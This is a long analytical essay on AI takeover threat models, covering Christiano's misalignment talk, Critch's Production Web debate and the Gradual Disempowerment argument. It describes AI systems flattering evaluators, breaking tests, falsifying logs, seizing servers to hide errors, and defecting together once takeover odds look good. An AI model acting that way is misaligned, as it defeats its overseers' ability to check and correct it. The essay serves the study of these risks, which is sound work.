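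In the interview Christiano also put more weight on people not trying very hard. By default, he pictured a world that would "gradually drift off the rails" as people understood less and less. He compared them to a rich man who gives orders to subordinates, finds that nothing happens and never learns whom to hold responsible. If people did push back hard, he expected something closer to violent conflict. He estimated that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance that people succeed.

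In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a later talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) described the route to catastrophe he considered most likely. In this scenario, few people understand the most important domains, so developers train AI systems on outcomes, and AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He ranked ways an AI system could cheat by how much checking they defeat. A system might flatter its evaluator, write code that breaks the tests, falsify logs or take over a server to hide its errors. In the most extreme case, AI systems together remove people's ability to correct any score.

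Christiano did not expect systems to move steadily along this range and give clearer warnings as they went. People would eventually detect and punish most of the smaller cheats, so a system that understood this would treat them as mistakes. It might then become honest, or wait for a cheat that nobody could reverse. He did not know which of these training would produce. He put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent, and expected that if the danger was real, laboratory experiments would probably provide clear evidence in advance.

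The talk also explained better than *What failure looks like* why many systems might turn on people at once. Like Ngo, Christiano compared the situation to a coup, which is worth joining only if enough others do. Suppose a system gains G if a takeover succeeds and loses L if it fails. It should join only if it thinks the chance of success exceeds L / (G + L). If L is nine times G, that threshold is 90 percent, and every system behaves well as long as its estimate is lower. A war, and then the first defections, would raise every system's estimate. The more easily AI systems could overpower people together, the smaller the shock needed to make them all defect.

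An audience member asked whether AI might take over one country first, such as North Korea. Christiano said it could, if systems would act for small, immediate gains, and that such a takeover would be valuable evidence. He worried that people would use the incident as a training example of what not to do, and that other systems would learn to attempt only something bigger.

The retellings differ in how much the failure depends on how the systems interact. In the 2021 story and the interview's logistics example, systems could ruin human oversight just by learning what training rewards. In the talk, the outcome also depends on how many systems act, because each one holds back as long as it expects the others to stop it.

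### How far people still understand AI's work

Software is a good place to look for the story's middle stage, in which people judge AI by its results because they cannot judge the work itself. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Half said each developer now submitted at least 25 percent more changes for review than before adopting AI tools, and 45 percent called code review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

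In the same survey, 47 percent said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 14 percent had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. In Christiano's story, the factory colludes with an auditor. An agent checking its own work can mislead the owner without collusion, because it is likely to miss errors caused by its own blind spots and the owner receives the same reassuring report.

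A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in finding that review was a problem. Some respondents may also be fairly confident, and some organizations may have a person check the code after the agent does. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a second survey with a similar result. It was done for Undo, a firm that sells tools for tracing software faults, and found that the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that manual checks still decide what reaches users.

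These findings fit an early part of the middle stage. Engineers lack the time to read what AI systems write, whereas Christiano's factory owner could not understand the designs with any amount of time. A lack of time can still lead to the same habit of judging work by its results, and engineers who stop reading code may lose the ability to understand it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, divides oversight of AI systems into auditing them before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterward in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how each of these might become harder as AI improves. People in Christiano's story lose all three, but investigation matters most, because every earlier repair depended on somebody eventually finding out what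 had really happened.

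## The Production Web: the same kind of story told as a failure of structure

On March 31, 2021, a week before Christiano posted his story about factories and sensors, Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The two stories have much the same plot, but Critch traced the disaster to competition among companies rather than to the motives of each machine, as Christiano did. In Critch's story, "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause".

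### Processes that continue whoever takes part

A robust agent-agnostic process involves many agents and tends to reach the same result whichever of them carries out each step. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Whoever is in front tends to choose the route, but different people may lead at different times, so the process is also agent-agnostic.

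It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere than by persuading that person to leave the group. Critch thought some dangers from AI might be similar. Aligning or shutting down one system might not stop the process, and could even be harder than changing the circumstances that drive it.

A process this robust probably has a control loop, some kind of feedback that brings it back on course. On the walk, stragglers hurry to rejoin their friends. In an economy, competition rewards fast producers and eliminates slow ones. Critch did not think such processes were agents, and he did not think all of them were harmful. He endorsed a proposal for companies to compete to supply ways of regulating AI, because that process might protect society even as individual companies came and went.

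### Three routes to the same ending

Version 1a of the Production Web begins when researchers publish a new method that combines language and planning. Software firms use it to build "management assistants", which analyze a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can supervise their staff directly. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces even the chief executive.

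Automated companies negotiate and close deals faster than others, and increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a production web, a network that can run without input from outside companies. One member develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers with software and robots, giving the workers very generous retirement packages.

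Each company's goal is, loosely, to maximize production in its industry. Its true objective is encoded in a huge, unreadable set of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices during the early boom. Banks run by people are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members cannot tell whether their own companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are getting very good deals. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

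In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs first. Software firms build coding assistants, some companies use these to create automated negotiators, and a management assistant comes later. Version 1c goes back to automating managers first but makes the banks and governments more capable. Some banks automate to keep up, so the companies don't need to abandon them, and governments demand detailed reports on the companies' spending and its benefits to society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must follow or lose significance. When citizens call for the companies to be shut down, governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

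Critch wrote three versions of the story, changing who acts and when but keeping the pressure to produce and the ending. He inferred that someone who identifies the pressure can predict the broad course of events without knowing which job or institution will automate first. This is a useful way to think about prediction, but the three versions do not test it, because Critch wrote them all to end alike.

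One reviewer asked every researcher they mentored to study the post, but was not convinced that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, as almost all the scenarios assume. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resent automation. If competition is weaker than Critch supposed, the feedback that makes the process robust is weaker too.

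A much faster version, 1d, takes less than two years. A company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to set up self-running organizations that arrange deals by email. These organizations win people over with free houses and food, and publish favorable news about themselves. Three of them then start covering the Earth with factories. To avoid fighting one another, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. The machines are very good at reaching agreements among themselves, but humanity is left without a useful one.

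### Two descriptions and two remedies

Critch's post describes the cause of the disaster in two ways. In the agent-focused description, many agents destroy humanity together, each playing a significant part but none being mainly responsible. The natural remedy is to give every agent a strong enough preference against marginalizing or killing people. In the agent-agnostic description, competition to produce creates processes that first exclude people from control and then eliminate them. The remedy is to reduce the competition to a tolerable level and introduce ways of doing business that are demonstrably more cooperative.

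Critch thought the two descriptions were compatible, just as chemistry and biology can both describe the body. He considered both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He also acknowledged that someone still had to work out what a "tolerable level" of competition would be in any particular industry.

The idea has many predecessors. Critch credits several, including Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of companies that run without people, Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on how societies get stuck in bad arrangements, Charles Perrow's work on accidents in tightly coupled systems, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's concept of structural risk.

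### Whether the companies are misaligned

Vanessa Kosoy replied in the comments that the failures looked like misalignment in the usual sense, because the management assistants and bargaining programs do not serve their own users and owners. Kosoy accepted that a world with many AI systems could raise additional technical problems: systems that serve different people might get in one another's way, and safe systems might have to compete with unsafe ones already in use. But Kosoy did not see either problem in the stories as Critch told them.

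Critch asked whether Kosoy was inferring misalignment from the bad ending or from a particular decision by a particular system. Christiano replied by pointing to several decisions. He argued that a company that served its shareholders would have no reason to value production for its own sake. It would automate, trade and produce as efficiently as its rivals, then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Its automated chief executive would tell the board openly what was going wrong. When food and oxygen ran short, its machines would work as hard to secure them as other machines work to secure electricity.

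Christiano added that competition already makes people produce and save a great deal, and that most of what they make eventually turns into things people want. He asked why this would change if aligned AI systems did the trading. Critch thought it was already changing to some extent, since many people feel that their employers use them in ways unconnected with their values. Christiano considered this a real and important complaint about who benefits from the economy, but thought it did not explain why companies would fail their own shareholders.

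Another commenter questioned what it means to serve shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, by trapping them as customers, or by ruining a rival in which they also own shares. An AI system that maximized the share price could therefore harm every owner. This is a good objection to treating the share price as the owners' goal, but it helps Critch's case less than it seems to. Christiano defines alignment in terms of what the operator wants, and shareholders presumably don't want to be poisoned, so a system that poisoned them to raise the share price would be optimizing a proxy for what they want.

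*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, later retold the story with different goals for the companies. The software learns its objectives by imitating human business leaders, and each company pursues a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status. This version explains better than "maximizing production" how a company might acquire its goal, because a system that copies executives could easily learn to value growth. It is also closer to Christiano's diagnosis, since the software learned from what executives did but missed why they, their shareholders or anyone else wanted growth.

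Critch and Russell nevertheless locate the failure in the interaction. In their analysis, AI spreads while it is still helping its users. Companies hand over control to work faster, and prefer to deal with other companies that have done the same. People cannot agree on when or how far to slow down. Once the automated companies can supply one another, neither their production nor their sales give them a reason to protect human welfare. As a remedy, Critch and Russell emphasize coordinated regulation with some foresight, which they compare to the rules that keep small, unnoticeable amounts of lead out of food.

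### How alignment could slip by degrees

Critch's main reply to Christiano was that alignment comes in degrees. In his fuller account, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the board's comments keep its decisions close to what the directors want. The directors then notice that these meetings slow the company down, and they tell the system to proceed without meeting them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but none can arrange this with the others, and competition law may prevent an agreement.

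Critch called this a bargaining failure, meaning an outcome that all parties dislike but could not agree to avoid. He regretted not using the phrase in the post. Each system does what the people in charge of it want, given what their competitors are doing. He wrote that each part of the web is aligned enough with the people who deal with it "that it is allowed to continue operating", while the whole web is misaligned with human culture.

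Christiano considered a system that keeps the board satisfied while drifting away from what the board wants to be a standard example of misalignment. An executive who takes the owners' property and returns it only under constant supervision is, similarly, more than slightly disloyal. Christiano did not object to measuring alignment by degrees, but he put the systems in the story near the bottom of the scale because they could do much better for their owners, know this, and do not care.

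A reader suggested that the two had different meetings in mind. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, and the boards are passing up an easy fix. But the system was badly misaligned from the start if each correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training it. The reader also thought that Critch's approach depends on good institutions being able to stay vigilant and keep imperfect systems in check indefinitely. Christiano's story from the following week describes a society that tries this and succeeds only for a while.

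Critch had a mathematical reason for distrusting the word "aligned" when it only means "nearly aligned". The number 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴,

which is effectively zero. Multiplying is the right model when small losses build on one another. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated executive hands its work to a successor, which hands it to another, and that each keeps 99.99 percent of whatever remains of the owners' aims. About half is left after 6,900 handovers, and practically nothing after a million. The same calculation applies if an enterprise depends on a million independent steps that all have to succeed, each with a 99.99 percent chance.

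The calculation does not apply to a million systems working side by side. If each has a 0.01 percent chance of going wrong, about 100 will, and the outcome depends on how much damage 100 can cause. Corrections also limit the loss. If the owners fully restore the executive's aims after every 1,000 handovers, the share that remains never falls below about 90 percent. The calculation therefore supports Critch only where errors accumulate uncorrected, so his story depends heavily on the boards canceling their meetings.

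Critch considered the possibility that systems aligned well enough would improve until they were perfectly aligned, but doubted this would happen unless they were very well aligned to begin with. He also thought that how well aligned they had to be at first might depend on the bargaining positions of everyone else involved.

### Two nearly aligned systems

One commenter asked whether Critch had in mind two AI systems that each give 90 percent of their weight to human values and 10 percent to controlling resources, but might still compete so ruthlessly that they make the Earth uninhabitable.

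As an invented example, suppose that either system can seize 100 units of resources from the other, and that each seizure reduces human welfare by 10 units. A system that seizes gains 0.1 × 100 for the resources and loses 0.9 × 10 for the harm, so its score is 1 higher than if it had not seized. This holds whatever the other system does, so both seize. Neither system ends up with more resources, human welfare falls by 20, and each system's score falls by 18. Both would have scored higher if they had agreed to leave each other alone.

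Christiano could rightly say that removing the 10 percent weight on resources would prevent the harm, as could Critch that a binding agreement would. But the weight might not come from a fault in training. If two owners really care that much about their own holdings, perfectly obedient systems will make the same choices for them, and only an agreement or a change in the owners would help.

The commenter was not sure that powerful systems would behave like this. A system trying to act in ways people would approve of on reflection would recognize that they do not want a ruined planet. Systems that are bad at bargaining should also be bad at acquiring resources, so it would be odd for them to dominate an economy. The commenter thought Critch's story required systems that bargain well over simple aims and badly over complicated ones. Critch did describe the web in roughly those terms. He thought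 companies would bargain successfully over production but fail to do so over preserving human values.

Another reader wondered why well-aligned executives would not solve the problem themselves, since many of them should independently foresee where the competition was heading, propose an arrangement to their boards and take it to other companies. Kosoy similarly thought that aligned systems could design more cooperative successors, and would have reason to if they thought their rivals might do the same. Critch preferred not to depend on this. He wanted developers to build systems that fit safely into society from the beginning, which he thought necessary to bring the risk of extinction below 1 or 3 percent. He also thought that the largest share of that risk came from problems other than the misalignment of individual systems.

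### Whether governments would be warned in time

Carl Shulman doubted that competition among companies could destroy humanity as long as governments had honest advice. By his rough figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had more than $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China had another $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than the threat of extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

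Shulman argued that if alignment worked well enough to stop AI advisers from lying about an approaching catastrophe, the advisers would warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was going to die. They would also help governments stop any company that tried to overthrow them. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown, because they are few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to accept a large cost and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman allowed that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

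Critch saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually relax their control over technology this century until humanity went extinct against its will. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at no more than about 3 percent. Shulman could imagine the United States and China knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but considered it unlikely. He also accepted that a machine rebellion might involve software from several companies or countries. But he found it very hard to explain how competing corporate boards could cause extinction without an extreme failure of single-single alignment, meaning the alignment of one AI system with one person or unified organization.

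A commenter offered a counterexample adapted from another of Critch's stories, about a war. In Critch's post, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each threatens total retaliation if it detects an attack, and a malfunction sets off a war that kills everyone. The machines could start the war by launching the weapons themselves or by misinforming the people who do. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, but Critch saw the practice of deterring threats with threats as part of the cause.

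In the commenter's version, leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are worse at strategy than anyone realizes. The systems recommend committing to near-instant retaliation and sincerely assure the leaders that this will not lead to catastrophe. A crisis triggers these commitments and starts a war. Either the war moves too fast for people to intervene, or the leaders decide the systems are still their best hope. The systems keep fighting until humanity is extinct or civilization cannot recover.

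Shulman answered that leaders would be unlikely to hand over such decisions so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI capable enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting the risk. Bargaining might still break down and lead to mutual destruction, but the AI should have given leaders a reasonable estimate of how likely that was.

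The commenter was less certain. Leaders who had seen AI outperform people in many fields might assume it was better at this one too, and competition could discourage them from checking. Armed forces have relied on overconfident bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because researchers had already built realistic tests of how AI handles conflict.

The war is a counterexample to the claim that intent alignment is sufficient, because an aligned system can still be incompetent. Shulman's answer is about how likely such a war is. The counterexample also involves a single fast, badly judged decision, whereas the slow versions of the Production Web require governments to ignore good advice for years. Another reader noticed this difference and could find no historical parallel for such a long failure to act, though the response to COVID-19 and the years before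 the Second World War came fairly close.

### What it costs to keep caring about people

Critch expected that organizations aiming only to acquire more resources would outcompete those that also have other aims, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. Suppose the average owner in an economy saves 99 percent and one person saves 95 percent, spending the rest on a good life. Christiano estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

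The exact figure depends on how growth works. If wealth earns a steady return and people reinvest a fixed part of that income, the economy grows as e^(0.99rt) and the person's wealth as e^(0.95rt), where r is the return and t is time. When the economy is 10⁴ times larger, the person's wealth is 10^(4 × 0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, times larger. The person has then kept about 69 percent of their original share, whatever the value of r.

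The result is different if people consume a fixed part of everything they own and their savings grow in steps. If savings double each period, the economy grows by a factor of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 and the person's wealth by 2 × 0.95 = 1.90. The economy takes about 13.5 periods to grow 10,000-fold, by which time the person's wealth relative to the economy is (1.90/1.98)^13.5, or about 0.57, of what it was at the start. With slower growth, the person goes through many more rounds of consumption before the economy reaches the same size.

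| Growth model | Original share kept | Growth in the person's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, saving 95% of income | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| Savings double each period | 57% | 5,700-fold |
| Savings grow by 10% each period | 1% | About 120-fold |

Christiano's estimate is slightly pessimistic in the first two cases and much too optimistic in the last. His argument therefore holds if people spend out of income or if growth is very fast, as he expected. In the last case the person still ends up far richer than before, but with a tiny share of the world, which would matter if richer rivals could seize the rest.

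Christiano did not think savings would decide who controlled the future. Taxes usually move much more wealth from high savers to low savers than differences in saving move the other way, and wars redistribute wealth even faster. A society that cared about people could also give everyone a rapidly improving life with a small fraction of its initial resources. He thought such a society would be at a serious disadvantage only if aligned AI was much harder to build than misaligned AI.

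Critch agreed that supporting humanity would be only a small burden in the long run. He was concerned about an earlier period, when a small difference in speed might determine which organizations everyone else copies. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares more about efficient business forms inside one of them, but the change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. The group makes its own culture more productive, and by the time the other culture feels threatened, the first culture's leaders can no longer control the group. The second culture then lets a similar group develop to keep up.

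### What the two sides settled, and what they left open

Christiano asked why the efficient group would win if its AI systems were no better than anyone else's, since people who want a good future can also invest to gain influence. Critch replied that these people would often do so by copying or investing in the efficient group, whose members could cooperate easily because they wanted the same simple thing. Christiano agreed that the group would have an advantage once everyone was copying it, but said this did not explain how it first got ahead.

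He then asked for one concrete example. Suppose the United States and China both have large widget industries. The two industries might grow faster than the rest of the economy if they shared their discoveries, but an American company that gave its discoveries to Chinese rivals would lose money, and competition would work against it. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited. The parts of a company that are best at making such deals might also care least about people, because competition selects them for speed and simplicity. They could gradually take over the company while each of their decisions looked good for it.

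*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of how European law applies to AI agents, reports that adaptive pricing algorithms at German gas stations colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. This small real case supports Critch's view that automated competitors can cooperate on a simple objective, and that people outside the deal can suffer as a result. But the higher margins went to the stations' owners, so the algorithms apparently served the companies that used them. The case doesn't show software taking a company away from its owners, which is what Christiano wanted explained.

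Critch and Russell describe an invented case that fits the structural diagnosis better than the Production Web does. Employers use a public algorithm to avoid hiring people who are likely to be arrested. Some innocent applicants resemble past offenders, cannot find work and turn to theft. Police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more of these people, which confirms the predictions. The employers and the police get the forecasts they asked for, and the harm comes from how those forecasts change people's lives. Aligning the algorithm better with each user would not necessarily help, but a law restricting the use of its forecasts might.

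By the end of the exchange, Christiano and Critch agreed on many points. Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, and that research on making cooperation easier could help reduce the risk of extinction. Critch denied that cooperation was the whole problem and described the failure as "failing to cooperate on alignment", which Christiano found broadly acceptable. Critch also accepted Shah's point that much better alignment or much better coordination would make the disaster unlikely in either story. Neither expected the market alone to make AI safe enough. Christiano thought many customers would be satisfied with systems that only appeared to do a good job, and Critch thought companies would deploy systems as soon as they were reliable enough to benefit their own stakeholders.

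Christiano and Critch still disagreed about which kind of research would help most, partly because they could not settle whether companies that disregard human interests would still have a large enough advantage to push the others aside if every AI system served its own users well. Christiano thought they would not, because preserving human values would put a company at very little disadvantage. Critch thought the difficulty of coordinating would make the disadvantage large, but he had not yet given an example that persuaded Christiano, and said he would try to clear up the confusion in another post.

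## Gradual disempowerment: the story without misaligned systems

Christiano and Critch argued over whether the companies in the Production Web were misaligned. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes a failure that does not require misalignment. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies even if every AI system did what its operator asked. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year.

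### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument in six steps:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labor and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
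4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. People who lose influence over one system find it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If people lose influence over all of them together, they may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had human workers. In the economy, people earn wages, and companies decide what to produce based on how people spend them. Workers can also quit or strike. If AI does nearly all the work more cheaply, most people lose their wages and can no longer put pressure on companies by withholding their labor, while companies can still prosper by selling to one another, to the state and to their owners.

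States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this gives citizens leverage. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd, for example, may refuse. A government that taxed AI companies and patrolled the streets with machines would depend less on its citizens' cooperation. It might still hold elections, but voters would have to rely on the rules alone, because they could no longer put pressure on the government by withholding taxes or refusing to serve.

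*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and needs little of its citizens' labor. The paper recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to do so. Its examples of rentier states are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it describes most of their citizens as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens but given them little political power. Oil states therefore support the claim about political leverage better than the claim about poverty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can last.

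Culture is the least familiar of the three cases. Ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so a movement that made its followers unable to feed themselves would not last long. If AI systems produce most writing, music and argument, and increasingly respond to one another's work, ideas that harm people could spread without that limit.

The invented city from Part I can show how the losses combine. Suppose every AI system in the city is loyal to the official who runs it. The mayor replaces clerks and police officers with cheaper machines, and after some years most of the city's revenue comes from data centers. The owners of one data center want water that a neighborhood uses. The mayor's adviser truthfully reports that refusing would cost the city more than the neighborhood pays in taxes. Residents can vote the mayor out, but the owners can pay for better campaigns than the residents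 can, and the next mayor will inherit the same budget.

None of this has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on machines need not lead to either. For instance, the city could still pass a law protecting the neighborhood's water. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that the means of correcting course also decay to reach their conclusion, so the sixth step relies heavily on the fifth.

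### What changed between 2019 and 2025

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Kulveit raised the hopeful possibility that proxies might represent human values, but warned that they could stop doing so with further scaling and evolution. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies a similar warning to whole institutions.

"Gradual Disempowerment" keeps much of Christiano's 2019 story, including the early prosperity and the competition that discourages anyone from stopping, and the fourth step of its argument is close to his Part I. But in his account, the failure becomes permanent mainly because misaligned systems hold on to power. The account by Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on power-seeking machines, because people cannot recover once they have lost what they used to bargain with.

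Readers often missed the difference. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a personal essay from February 2025, Kulveit complained that they reduced the argument to a familiar one, such as a multipolar scenario or a retelling of Christiano's story about influence-seeking patterns. The researcher Tom Davidson spent a couple of days with the paper before publishing *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that August, and thought its most distinctive version resembled Part I, perhaps with somewhat better-aligned AI. This is true if the systems are mildly misaligned, but it does not fit the mayor's adviser, who is honest and does what the mayor wants.

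Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. The story can happen in a world of aligned systems if the word means that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. It cannot happen if an aligned system carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, because hardly anyone would want to be powerless. Christiano's definition is closer to the first, but it leaves open who the operator is, which Kulveit considers the important question. The more capable an AI system is, the more likely it is that a large company or a government built it. By the time superintelligent systems exist, weaker AI will already have changed those organizations and reduced the part people play in them. Kulveit argues that anyone who imagines the superintelligence serving them personally is assuming that somebody has already restructured society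 in their favor.

### Owners, officials and everyone else

Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that they will still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems earn wages, developers can quickly make more computing hardware, and the competition may push those wages down to what it costs to run the machines. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and distribute the money.

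Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners. After full automation it produces 300, all of which go to owners. People as a group have three times as much as before, but a person who lived on wages has no income unless an owner or a government provides it. Davidson agrees that automation points strongly toward concentrated wealth, but he objects that some humans still hold that wealth, so humanity as a whole has not lost power.

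He makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of it, but people with money will decide what sells. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing. He did not consider this argument conclusive, and much of it depends on people keeping their wealth.

Kulveit had described this pattern six months earlier as a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem is always somewhere else. Someone worried about wages is told that the state will redistribute income. Someone worried that the state might stop serving people is told that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it, and someone worried about cultural drift is told that economics or government will correct it. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but they all rely on institutions that are becoming less dependent on people at the same time. Kulveit's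 argument is strong for ordinary citizens but weaker against Davidson's point about owners and officials, who already hold power and do not need another institution to give it to them.

A commenter on the forum post that announced *Gradual disempowerment* made the same complaint. The commenter wanted a simple scenario, plausible at every step, that ends with AI systems colonizing the stars for purposes no human endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge. Davidson could construct such scenarios, but he guessed that everyone losing power with technical alignment solved was ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

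Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026) gives a reason to doubt that ownership is enough. It concerns the same gap between being rich and being secure, though its main text does not mention gradual disempowerment. Ngo uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. Economists usually weigh the gains and losses from small changes, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, a tyrant who executes people for seeming disloyal, even rarely, may lead everyone else to punish dissidents to prove their own loyalty.

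Ngo's other examples are more ordinary. American companies moved manufacturing abroad because it was efficient, and now even most US military supply chains depend on production in China. A tax on land values might force a community center to close or earn as much as a shop would on the same site. In both cases the gain is easy to measure, but the loss matters only when someone needs to resist pressure.

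By this argument, shares in an automated economy are worth only what courts, police and armies will enforce. A person might own a thousandth of the world's machines and still depend on other people's machines for food, protection and news. Ngo counts Christiano and Shulman among the forecasters who lean heavily on economic reasoning, such as Christiano's calculation about savers in the Production Web dispute. He also credits these forecasters with large successes, including predicting how AI would spread through society and how much investment it would attract. One explanation he considers is that economics works well while institutions are stable, but politics matters more over longer periods.

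Ngo offers these cases as intuitions and hopes for a formal theory. Davidson could answer that an owner with loyal AI systems can use some of them to prepare for the worst. This is plausible for a head of state but much less so for a pensioner with an index fund, which is why Davidson suggests giving everyone money from taxes on AI that they must invest, spending only the returns. That would maintain incomes without a new political decision each year, although a government would still have to enforce the rule.

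### Why people with loyal advisers might not act

Davidson's most important objection concerns the people, perhaps several dozen, who control the leading countries and AI companies. He could not see why they would keep competing until they lost power if they had truthful AI to warn them. He thought they were probably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating once but does better over time if both cooperate. The objection resembles Shulman's argument that a handful of governments with honest advisers could agree to slow down.

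How reassuring this is depends on whether the game really repeats. Suppose that two powers each gain 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A power that races alone gets 5 points that year, after which the other retaliates and both race forever. Holding back is then the better choice for a power that values each year's points more than half as much as the previous year's. But if one year of racing alone gives a power a permanent lead worth 5 points every year, the rival's retaliation can't deter it, and racing is always the better choice. Truthful advisers would explain this accurately to both sides, but the incentives would remain the same.

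They might change it by helping the two sides make an agreement that each can check. Davidson himself raised a difficulty with this when he tried to make the best case for the paper. One country's AI system would have to inspect the code and training data of the other country's system before trusting it. The other country might refuse, fearing that the inspecting system, which nobody has verified either, would pass on what it learned.

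Ordinary people have a larger version of the same problem. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one reader suggested that people would be safe if each had an aligned AI representing their interests. One of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned representatives might be unable to solve important collective action problems in people's favor. An excellent AI adviser might tell a resident of the invented city that the city will soon not need her. It would also have to tell her that she would lose a job by giving up AI and would barely slow the process. If she asked it to help force the government to change, the company that built it might not allow it to.

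Advisers could help thousands of residents find one another and act together, which is difficult and expensive for people now. So the reply shows only that loyal advice is not guaranteed to be enough. Whether it would usually be enough depends on how fast events move and how much leverage people still have when they organize.

People may also prefer advisers that are not fully honest. In the scenario Davidson gives as the best case for the paper's argument, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the companies' models for customers. Customers like assistants that flatter them and approve of their choices. Developers stop offering assistants that tell the truth about subjects that make the developers look bad. Governments want to hear that competition is justified. Some people start to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world,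 partly because the belief excuses what they are already doing. Powerful people do not expect to die, so they have little selfish reason to object.

Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still did not consider it a large risk. Employees of AI companies would have strong reasons to want truthful models for their own use, and models that are honest where people can check them might be honest elsewhere too. The scenario also lacks some of what made the paper distinctive, because an adviser that hides an approaching catastrophe when customers dislike bad news is pursuing a proxy, as the systems in Part I do. This can be an alignment failure even if the developer knew how to build something better.

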